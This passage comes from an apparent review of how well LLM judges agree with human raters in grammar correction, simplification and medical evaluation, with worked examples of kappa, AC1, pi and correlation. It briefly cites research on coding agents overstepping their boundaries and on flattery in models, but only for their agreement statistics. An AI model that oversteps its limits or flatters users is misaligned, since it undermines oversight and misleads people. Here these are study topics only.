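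They also warn that GPT-4 might favour ChatGPT, which comes from the same company, though they could neither confirm nor rule this out. The ranks show little sign of it. Compared with the people's average rank, GPT-4 placed ChatGPT higher on three criteria, lower on four and level on three. It favoured the references much more consistently, placing them higher than the people did on nine of the ten criteria and level on the other. The study's other main finding, that people rate the references of popular datasets well below the best models' outputs, would have been much weaker with GPT-4 as the only reviewer.

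Other researchers have since cited the study as general support for grading with GPT-4. Islam, Shaheer and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Question Generation and Answer Evaluation using NLP*, trained three small open models to write exam questions and assess students' answers. They used GPT-4 to rank responses from these models and GPT-3.5, arguing that human evaluation is slow, costly and inconsistent. They cited Sottana and colleagues for the claim that GPT-4's evaluation aligns with human evaluation, and they report no human check of the rankings.

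The citation doesn't support that use. Sottana and colleagues tested neither task, and found that agreement varied a lot between the three they did test. They also compared rankings of system averages, while Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the responses to each prompt. Some of Islam and colleagues' results are probably right anyway. GPT-4 ranked Falcon 7B last more than 85% of the time, and the researchers noticed that Falcon often produced gibberish. The comparison between the top two models is less certain. GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5 first for 58% of the answer assessments and Mistral 7B first for 40%, but nothing in Sottana and colleagues' study shows that teachers would have agreed.

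### Later tests of judges on correction

Researchers have tested judges of grammatical correction more thoroughly since 2023, mostly with a dataset called SEEDA. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, built it from the judgments of three native English speakers, who compared corrections by modern systems and human editors. They did this once by checking individual edits and once by ranking whole corrected sentences.

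People agreed much less on single corrections than one might expect from the alphas of Sottana and colleagues. Cohen's kappa between two people was 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.28 for edits. When the same person judged the same material twice, it was 0.71 and 0.61. The two ways of judging also gave different results. In one case, a correction tied for first when a person checked its edits but came last when the same person ranked the sentence. Kappa between a person's edit-based and sentence-based judgments was 0.36 across single sentences and 0.83 once the researchers combined the judgments into rankings of systems.

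In a follow-up paper, *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), the same three researchers tested GPT-4 on this data. They noted that Sottana and colleagues had used only a few systems. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 preferred the same correction as the people in 78% to 80% of pairs. Telling it to concentrate on fluency raised this to 82% or 83%. Across 12 sets of corrections, the scores it gave the systems had a Pearson correlation (which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks) of 0.91 to 0.97 with the people's scores.

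These results are better than we would expect from the 2023 study, but the task was easier in one respect. GPT-4 had to say which correction was better overall, so it couldn't be penalised for confusing meaning with grammar.

The SEEDA work also shows that relying on four systems is risky. When Kobayashi and colleagues took four neighbouring systems at a time from the human ranking, the correlations of most older metrics swung between positive and negative. With eight systems they were fairly stable. GPT-4 was more stable than the older metrics, but its correlation still dropped sharply for one group of four. Neighbouring systems are a hard test, though, because they are close in quality, and the four outputs in the 2023 study were often further apart.

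Newer models have improved only a little on GPT-4. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, report that GPT-5 matched people's preferences on 83% of SEEDA pairs, against 80% for GPT-4. They also trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on other SEEDA judgments, and it reached 84%. Training a small model on the raters' own choices therefore worked at least as well as using a far larger general model, although the small model may have learned preferences specific to those three raters.

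A judge can also do reasonably well on pairs and still rank systems badly. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper successor to GPT-4, in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. When it judged whole sentences, it agreed with people on about 74% of pairs, but its scores for the 12 sets of corrections had a Pearson correlation of only 0.08 to 0.20 with the human scores. Adding two sets of very fluent corrections raised this to about 0.75, probably because people and the judge both put those two near the top. GPT-4 had done far better on the original 12 sets, but with a different prompt, which may explain part of the gap.

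Ryu and colleagues also asked four people to judge 100 pairs of corrections, letting them call a pair too difficult. At least three people chose the same correction in only 50 pairs. A panel of GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 had already voted on all 100, and its majority matched the people on 35 of those 50. When the panel was unanimous, it matched them on 24 of 31 pairs, or 77%. When it split two to one, it matched them on 11 of 19, which is hardly better than guessing. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning that a verdict is unreliable, though people found many of the same pairs hard.

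Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, used this kind of warning to decide when to bring in people. Their study shares an author and a dataset with the 2023 one. They took 1,730 corrections in which a specially trained GPT-4o differed from the reference, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 judge whether one version was better or both were valid. The two judges agreed in 64% of cases, and two human experts decided the rest. Overall, GPT-4o's version was better in 36% of cases, the reference was better in 26%, and both were equally valid in 38%. This fits the finding by Sottana and colleagues that references are often no better than a good model's output.

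When both judges agreed, they called the two versions equally valid in about a fifth of cases. When they disagreed, the experts called the versions equally valid in more than two-thirds of cases, so many of the disagreements were over pairs in which neither version was better.

Labib and colleagues report that the judges agreed with human experts 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. The judges seem well short of the kappa of 0.975 between the two experts, but we should be wary of using that figure as a baseline. It is unusually high for this task, given the 0.41 on SEEDA, and it comes from the cases that the judges had found hardest. The SEEDA studies report how often judges match people's preferences, but not how often people match each other on the same measure. So a good judge now agrees with people on roughly four pairs in five, but it is still unclear whether another person would agree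 more often.

### Later tests of judges on simplification

There is less evidence on simplification, and the human ratings are often poor. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, measured how consistently people had scored simplified sentences from Newsela, the source that Sottana and colleagues used. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when scores depend little on the output, was 0.21 for meaning, 0.15 for fluency and 0.05 for simplicity. The outputs and raters differed from those in the 2023 study, but that study's much higher alphas among people, 0.63 to 1.00, show how much disagreement averaging over 100 texts can hide.

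A panel of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was much more consistent on the same material, at 0.64 to 0.67. The judges could still be wrong, and no judge can agree closely with people whose scores are mostly noise.

People agreed much more when they had better material and instructions. Liu, Nam and colleagues collected new simplifications from four models of very different sizes and gave three language-technology experts a clear rubric. The experts' agreement was 0.67, slightly above the judges' 0.62. The wide range of quality must have made agreement easier, and the sample was only 80 simplifications. Still, the low figures for the older data seem to come partly from poor sentences and vague instructions, so they are a weak standard for any judge.

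Judges have done less well where people do agree. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German, alpha was 0.75 among three people and 0.54 among three model judges. The judges and the people agreed closely on good simplifications, but the judges gave between 40 and 100 points to a distinct group of outputs that people scored below 20.

*German4All* (2025) found a fault closer to the one GPT-4 seems to have had with meaning. The project rewrites German text for readers at different levels, so a rewrite can be too simple as well as too complex. The judge's scores mostly resembled the human evaluation. They differed most on complexity, where the judge tended to rate how complex the text was rather than whether it suited the intended reader.

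## How the choice of statistic changes the verdict

Sottana and colleagues' agreement figures were fragile partly because they were based on the ranks of only four systems. More data would help with that, but a judge can still look better or worse than people on the same verdicts, depending on whether a researcher reports percent agreement, kappa, a correlation or a ranking.

### One agreement figure, two kappas

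Suppose a judge and a person mark two sets of 100 answers as pass or fail, and agree on 88 answers in each set. Each rater passes 90 answers in the first set, where most are good, and 50 in the second.

| | Each passes 90 | Each passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 84 | 44 |
| Only the judge passes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the person passes | 6 | 6 |
| Both fail | 4 | 44 |
| Agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
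| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the first set, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. In the second set, chance agreement is 0.5, so κ = (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76.

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the first set, the judge also failed four of the ten answers the person failed, compared with 44 of 50 in the second. A judge that passed every answer in the first set would agree with the person on 90 answers, two more than this judge did, but its kappa would be zero. Norman and colleagues complain that most checks of judges still rely on exact agreement, which they say systematically overstates how well a judge can tell answers apart.

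*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined whether models can replace people in finding the sentence pairs that should be flagged in *BLiMP*, a grammar test. Only about 5.5% of pairs should be flagged, so flagging nothing would match the majority of people about 94.5% of the time. A panel of models matched the majority on 94.9% of pairs, while a single person matched it on 86.9%. But the panel found only 11% of the pairs it should have flagged, and the person found 47%. The person also raised many false alarms, since only 16% of their flags were right, compared with 29% of the panel's.

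### Whether kappa is unfair to lopsided data

The usual objection to kappa is that it can fall for reasons unrelated to the judge. A judge might agree with a person on 88% of the answers the person passes and 88% of those the person fails. Its kappa is 0.76 if the person passes half the answers, 0.53 if the person passes 90%, and 0.20 if the person passes 98%. The judge is equally good in all three cases, so kappas from datasets with different pass rates aren't comparable.

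*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their boundaries, has an extreme example. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with people on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity explains why a few disagreements could lower kappa so much, but it doesn't show that the judge was reliable. If people flag two cases in 100 and the judge flags two different ones, they agree on 96% of cases and kappa is −0.02. When violations are this rare, a kappa at or below zero usually means that the judge and the people flagged almost none of the same cases.

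Some researchers use other statistics for lopsided data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that a guesser picks every verdict equally often. With two verdicts, it is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. It is therefore 0.76 for both sets in the example and adds no information to percent agreement.

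Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two verdicts, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' pass rates. This is 0.18 in the first set and 0.5 in the second, giving AC1 values of 0.85 and 0.76. AC1 is therefore higher in the first set, whereas kappa is higher in the second. The judge that passed everything in the first set would have an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 is stable when one verdict dominates but is a poor guide to whether a judge can find rare faults.

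The safest course is to publish the full table of counts. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs, does this for six checks of its judge, each on 100 items. In one check, the judge agreed with the majority of three people on 89 items, and the counts give a kappa of 0.76. The counts also show that the judge's errors leaned towards acceptance, which no single statistic would have shown. It accepted 7 of the 37 items that people rejected, but rejected only 4 of the 63 that people accepted.

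### What "substantial agreement" means

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and 0.81 to 1.00 as almost perfect, and treats these bands as a convention, not a rule. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test on legal appeals, calls a kappa of 0.452 between its judge and experts "substantial", though that value is moderate on this scale.

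The labels are of very little use even when researchers apply them correctly. In the worked example, 88% agreement counts as "fair" in one set and "substantial" in the other. The scale also leaves out how well people agree with each other.

### High agreement with very different scores

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024; unrelated to Soumik's paper of the same name) tested judges on a task where people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models marked each answer as correct or incorrect using a list of accepted answers. The study also marked the answers with two simple rules, one of which, "contains", passes any response that includes an accepted answer word for word. Three people marked a sample of 1,200 answers and each matched the majority 98.5% of the time on average, so only one person marked each of the remaining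 answers.

Besides percent agreement, the team reported Scott's pi, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled pass rate. Kappa uses each rater's own pass rate, so it penalizes a judge less than pi does for being more lenient than people. The difference is usually small. If a person passes 60 of 100 answers and the judge passes the same 60 plus 20 more, kappa is 0.55 and pi is 0.52.

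Nearly all the judges had high percent agreement, but their pi varied widely. The last two columns here are a recalculation from the scores that each judge gave the nine models:

| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score (people: 69.8) | Largest gap from people on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6 | −4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8 | +18.3 |
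| "Contains" rule | 0.64 | 55.0 | −21.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0 | +26.3 |

Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, yet it scored one model at 82.75 when people scored that model at 56.5. Its pi of 0.59 is a much better warning of this gap. But a high pi doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores will be close to people's either. Thakur and colleagues write that the best judges' scores were within 5 points of people's, but their full table has gaps of 7.5 points for Llama 3 70B and 8.25 for Llama 3.1 70B.

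A judge's scores differ more from human scores when its errors mostly go in one direction. The team estimated that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each gave the right verdict 87% of the time. In the remaining cases, GPT-4 Turbo passed an estimated 69% of answers, almost the same as the overall human pass rate, so its errors nearly cancelled out. Llama 3 70B passed an estimated 90%, which raised the scores it gave.

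Percent agreement limits how far apart two raters' pass rates can be, because the gap can't exceed the share of answers on which they disagree. At 98% agreement, the pass rates must be within two percentage points of each other. At 80%, they could differ by as much as 20 points, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

The paper concludes that even the best judges are well behind people, since people reached a pi of 0.96. But that figure compares each person with a majority that includes their own vote. With three raters and two possible verdicts, 98.5% agreement with the majority implies about 97% agreement between two people, and a pi of roughly 0.92. The best judges are still behind, but by about half as much as the paper suggests. None of these statistics shows that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the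 required answer.

### Exam answers in Portuguese

Correcting for chance can also make a judge that seems close to people look much further from them. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, judged whether each answer met each criterion on a list, and two people did the same for 200 criteria.

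| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Judge and first person | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Judge and second person | 87.0% | 0.64 |

The judge agrees with each person less than the two people agree with each other, by 5 to 7.5 points in percent agreement and by 0.13 to 0.18 in kappa. The gap looks larger in kappa because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was about 69% since answers met most of the criteria. The counts may be the clearest comparison. The two people disagreed on 11 criteria, while the judge disagreed with one of them on 21 and with the other on 26, roughly twice as often.

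Santos and colleagues describe the judge's agreement as substantial, which is correct on the Landis and Koch scale, and treat this as support for using the judge. But the agreement is below their own human baseline, by an amount that is uncertain because the 200 criteria came from only 11 questions. Most of the judge's errors were wrong passes, which they consider preferable to wrong fails in a test that ranks models. That is true only if the judge is equally lenient to every model.

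### Graded scales

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out formulas from scientific data. In one part, GPT-5.4-mini judges how much of a hidden formula a model has recovered, on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Five researchers scored 135 submissions without seeing the judge's scores.

The judge gave the same score as the majority of experts on 66.7% of submissions, but its weighted kappa was 0.84. Of the 45 mismatches, 43 were only one level apart, a difference that weighted kappa hardly penalises.

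Which figure matters depends on how people will use the scores. If they average the scores over many problems, near misses in both directions mostly cancel, and weighted kappa is the better guide. If they want to count how often a model recovered the complete formula, they need to know how often the judge confuses 0.75 with 1, an error that weighted kappa barely penalizes. The team also reports that 98.5% of the judge's scores were within one level of the experts', which is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because two raters picking among five levels at random would be within one level of each other 52% of the time.

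Pairs of experts had an average weighted kappa of 0.84, the same as the judge's. This is good evidence for the judge, although the judge was compared with the experts' majority score while the experts were compared with one another, which favours the judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues also spread their sample across the levels of the scale, which tends to raise weighted kappa above what it would be on ordinary data, where scores bunch together. They don't give the experts' exact agreement with each other, so it isn't clear whether 66.7% is low. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, three people using a five-point scale agreed exactly only 51% of the time.

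Merging the levels of a rating scale also changes the result. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test on newly coined Korean words, Claude Opus 5 agreed with an expert on 81.3% of judgments on a three-level scale, with a kappa of 0.72. Merging the three levels into two raised agreement on the same judgments to 89.3% and kappa to 0.77. Leaving out ties similarly raises agreement in pairwise comparisons.

Even the human baseline depends on the statistic. Four people labelled 168 images for *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026). On average, pairs of them agreed exactly 57.6% of the time and had a weighted kappa of 0.531. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters that gives no credit for near misses, was 0.350. A judge with a kappa of 0.45 would be above or below human level depending on which kappa was the baseline.

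### Correlation and leniency

Pearson correlation, like rank correlation, doesn't detect leniency. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows why researchers need to report leniency separately. In that study, nine people scored 300 answers by GPT-2, a very small model, from 0 to 100. Two judges that can run on a personal computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored the same answers.

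| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the people's scores | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of the error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

The two judges have similarly low correlations, with 95% intervals that overlap heavily, but Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, against 9.5 for Qwen. Going by the last two rows together, scoring too high accounts for about 92% of Llama's total error and about 76% of Qwen's. Subtracting 23 points from each of Llama's scores would remove the average bias but leave the correlation unchanged at 0.275, so Llama would still be bad at telling good answers from poor ones.

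The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain these results. But both judges are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about stronger ones.

A judge can also rank outputs much as a person does but give them scores that are further apart. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had one person and a judge rate code before and after a model cleaned it up. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the person's, a disagreement that the correlation alone does not show. With one rater and 20 pairs of programs, it is hard to tell whose estimate was better.

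The measured bias also depends on which human rater the judges are compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters considered 52%, 54% and 70% of the same 50 responses appropriate. All four judges were more lenient than the strictest rater, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Compared with the most lenient rater, they ranged from 4 points stricter to 14 points more lenient.

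### Rankings of systems and scores for single outputs

In machine translation, system-level and item-level results can differ widely. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT-4 score translated sentences from 0 to 100, with a human translation as the reference. They compared its scores with those of professionals, who had marked the errors in each translation. The data covered three language pairs and 54 sets of translations.

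When scores are averaged for each system, GPT-4 put 89.8% of pairs of systems in the same order as the professionals did, compared with 85.0% for MetricX XXL, the best earlier metric. On single sentences, GPT-4's Kendall correlation with the professionals was only 0.36 to 0.38. Without ties, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that GPT-4 ordered 68% of pairs as the professionals did.

GPT-4 gave a score of exactly 95 to more than half of the translations, so ties were common. When two good translations of the same sentence both get 95, their scores don't show which is better. But over about 2,000 sentences, a better system gets 95 more often, so its average score is higher.

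The better judge for choosing between translation systems may not be the better one for finding bad sentences. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), working without a reference translation, ordered 86.1% of system pairs correctly, slightly more than MetricX XXL. On single sentences it was far worse, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.29, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for MetricX XXL. Kocmi and Federmann don't report how well one group of professionals would have reproduced another's ranking, so neither result shows human-level judging.

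Single verdicts are still hard for judges in 2026. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. When people preferred one of two rebuilt figures, the judge had also scored that figure higher 72.4% of the time. When the judge's two scores were less than two points apart, agreement fell to 46.7%, no better than guessing. With ties included, kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28.

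More verdicts can make up for noisy judgments but not for biased ones. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of chatbots between which Chatbot Arena voters had a clear preference. For 22 of the pairs, 25 verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce that preference reliably. Eight pairs required 50 or more human votes, so on this measure the two judges were more efficient than people. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the voters' preference on eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16.

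High item-level agreement doesn't rule out this kind of bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that a judge with high agreement on the standard measures can still often report a nonexistent difference between two systems. It recommends always using some human labels to correct for the judge's bias before comparing systems.

### Sampling error and sparse overlap

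Many checks of judges use about 100 items, which is enough to identify a bad judge but rarely enough to show that a good one matches people. If a judge agrees with a person on 88 of 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%. For kappa, the width also depends on the pass rate. In the worked example, the interval is about 0.63 to 0.89 when each rater passes 50 answers, but 0.04 to 0.62 when each passes 90. With the second interval, the judge's agreement could be barely better than chance or high enough that most papers would call it substantial.

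The interval is so wide because kappa then depends on a few failed answers. If the judge had failed one more of the ten answers the person failed, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.41. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of the same problem in checks of 100 texts. In four of its studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and Krippendorff's alpha between people was below 0.45 even though they agreed more than 85% of the time.

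Comparing two agreement rates takes even more data. If two people agree on 88% of answers and a judge agrees with people on 83%, a study needs roughly 800 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. It needs fewer if the judge tends to disagree with people on the same answers that people disagree on with each other. "No significant difference" on 100 answers is therefore weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

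A human baseline can use only items that at least two people have rated, and a shortage of such items is often its main limit. Experts are expensive, so researchers often divide the items among them. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) includes a set of 53 counselling sessions split among four experts, with only six sessions in common. On those six, two experts gave the same overall rating 42% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time, but alpha was just 0.24. The paper attributes the low alpha to how little the ratings of the six sessions varied. A judge could easily beat 0.24, but that would be almost no evidence that it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other.

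In another of the paper's datasets, all four experts rated the same 24 sessions. A single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.53, and the average of all four had a reliability of 0.82. A judge therefore has to match 0.53 to replace one expert and 0.82 to replace the panel.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's models, shows how unstable a human baseline can be when people don't all rate the same responses. Its five raters supplied 236 ratings of 73 responses. Kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.58, excluding one pair who had only 18 responses in common, all given the same label by one of them. On the responses that all five rated, Fleiss' kappa was 0.31. The judge's kappa with the combined human ratings was higher, at 0.78, but its interval was wide (0.42 to 1.00) because only nine responses were positive.

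Statistical methods can make better use of scattered labels, but none can recover a human standard from labels that contain almost no agreement. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method for old programming languages such as COBOL, where few experts are left to check a judge. Omar and colleagues' test also works with scattered labels, but they advise against using it when agreement between people is below 0.2, because at still lower levels a judge whose labels carry no information starts to pass.

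### Matching the statistic to the use

| Use of the judge | Statistic that answers the question | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding single cases, such as whether an answer passes | Percent agreement and kappa, with the full table of counts | Measure people's agreement with each other on the same items, in the same way |
| Finding rare faults | Share of faults caught, and share of flags that are right | Include enough faulty items, since 100 ordinary ones may contain only a few |
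| Giving grades where near misses do little harm | Weighted kappa or the interval form of alpha, with the average error | Check that the grades in the sample are as varied as in real use |
| Giving grades where each boundary matters | Exact agreement at each boundary | Don't merge levels that lead to different decisions |
| Reporting a system's pass rate or average score | Judge's average minus people's average, for each system | State which people set the standard |
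| Choosing the better of several systems | Share of system pairs in the same order as in the human ranking | Test systems that are close in quality |
| Estimating how much better one system is | Difference between the systems in the judge's scores, beside the same difference in people's scores | Don't rely on a rank correlation |
| Replacing one member of a panel of raters | The alternative annotator test, or a similar comparison with each person left out in turn | Set the allowance for a cheaper rater in advance |

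## Judging work that needs specialist knowledge

A suitable statistic doesn't help if the human raters can't assess the work. Most people can say which of two diet plans is easier to follow, but may not notice that one is dangerous for someone with diabetes. Specialist work needs expert raters, and GPT-4 agreed with experts much less often than with the graduate students who rated MT-bench.

### Dietitians and psychologists

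Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians, with an average of 9.6 years' experience, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 15.2. Each group compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions from its own field. The experts picked the better answer overall and on each of two narrower points, such as accuracy or clarity, and explained their choices. GPT-4 did the same, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. Ten lay people per field later gave their overall preferences.

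| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

The 68% and 64% in the paper's abstract are the results with the expert prompt. Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement. The experts closed about half the gap between guessing and perfect agreement, while GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt closed 28% of it in dietetics and 20% in mental health.

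These figures are less precise than they look. All of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests each is a share of the 25 questions. If so, the expert prompt raised agreement by one question in each field, and GPT-4 matched lay people on only four or five more questions than it matched experts. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay people and experts (p < 0.0001), but a gap of that size on 25 questions could easily be chance. Their test presumably treated different people's votes on the same question as independent. If GPT-4 was compared with the experts' combined verdict, agreement was also easier for it than for the experts, who were compared with each other.

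The direction of the result is still believable, because Bavaresco and colleagues also found that models agree more closely with non-experts than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences, but didn't test that explanation.

On the narrower questions, GPT-4's agreement with the experts varied widely:

| Question | Dietetics: ordinary prompt | Dietetics: expert prompt | Mental health: ordinary prompt | Mental health: expert prompt |
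|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Each field had 50 of these questions across five categories, so each percentage is based on about ten questions. Even the fall in clarity from 70% to 40% is a difference of only three questions. These samples are too small to show which aspects GPT-4 judges well, but the table gives little reason to think that telling a model to be an expert makes it judge like one.

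In their written explanations, experts raised problems that GPT-4 often missed. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another wanted an answer to warn about the dangers of the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it gave a person a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often repeated details from the answers instead, or noted how well they followed the instructions.

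GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could use. One psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. However, both GPT-4 and the experts favored answers that sent people to a professional, and such referrals are easy to spot in the text.

### Why other healthcare studies report more agreement

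A much larger body of evidence looks better for judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In the 13 studies they compare on percent agreement, judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In the ten they compare on Cohen's kappa, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, whereas many of the reviewed studies asked something narrower. In one, the judge checked 13,290 individual statements from hospital summaries against patient records, and agreement was 89%. Agreement was 73% for counselling responses, where the criteria were more subjective.

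Agreement depends less on how new the judge model is than one might expect. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the review, but the lowest agreement figure, 66%, came from the much newer GPT-5.2. Its task was to decide whether a medical term matched a database entry exactly, was broader or narrower, or was unrelated. The highest figure came from a panel of four fairly cheap models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

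Agreement also depends on what the judge is compared with. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The review gives no human baseline for its ranges.

Selective publication is a risk with all such checks and may have raised the figures further. Fewer than one in ten of the 134 studies contributed to either range. There is no direct evidence of selection, but the median of 83% is a poor guide to what an untested judge would achieve.

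Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, provide a better test of recent judges because they include the human baseline. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 the published scoring rubrics from earlier medical studies and compared the judges' scores with those of physicians:

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of the three judges |
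|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of journal cases (NEJM CPCs) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Clinical reasoning (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Management decisions (Grey Matters) | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best judge reached the physicians' level on three of the five tasks, but the best judge varied by task, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude's scores averaged 17 points below the physicians' on the journal cases and 4 points above on the emergency cases.

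### HealthBench and disagreement among physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a response meets criteria written by physicians. OpenAI validated these judgments against physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the result as a macro F1 of 0.709 and says the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%.

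For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases that should get the verdict and do. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

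GPT-4.1 therefore did much better than it would have by marking every criterion as met, but the physicians' agreement with each other was modest. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, nearly all of which had only two physicians. Given how often they marked criteria as met, that implies a kappa of slightly under 0.4. Agreement was similar on a Japanese adaptation of the test. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found that two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

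Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how much physicians disagreed. The clearest pattern was that physicians disagreed more when the question was ambiguous or left out information. They disagreed on 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.4% where the question was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

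Doctors can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, as long as they know what the patient asked. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from the particular combination of response and criterion or from chance, which can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

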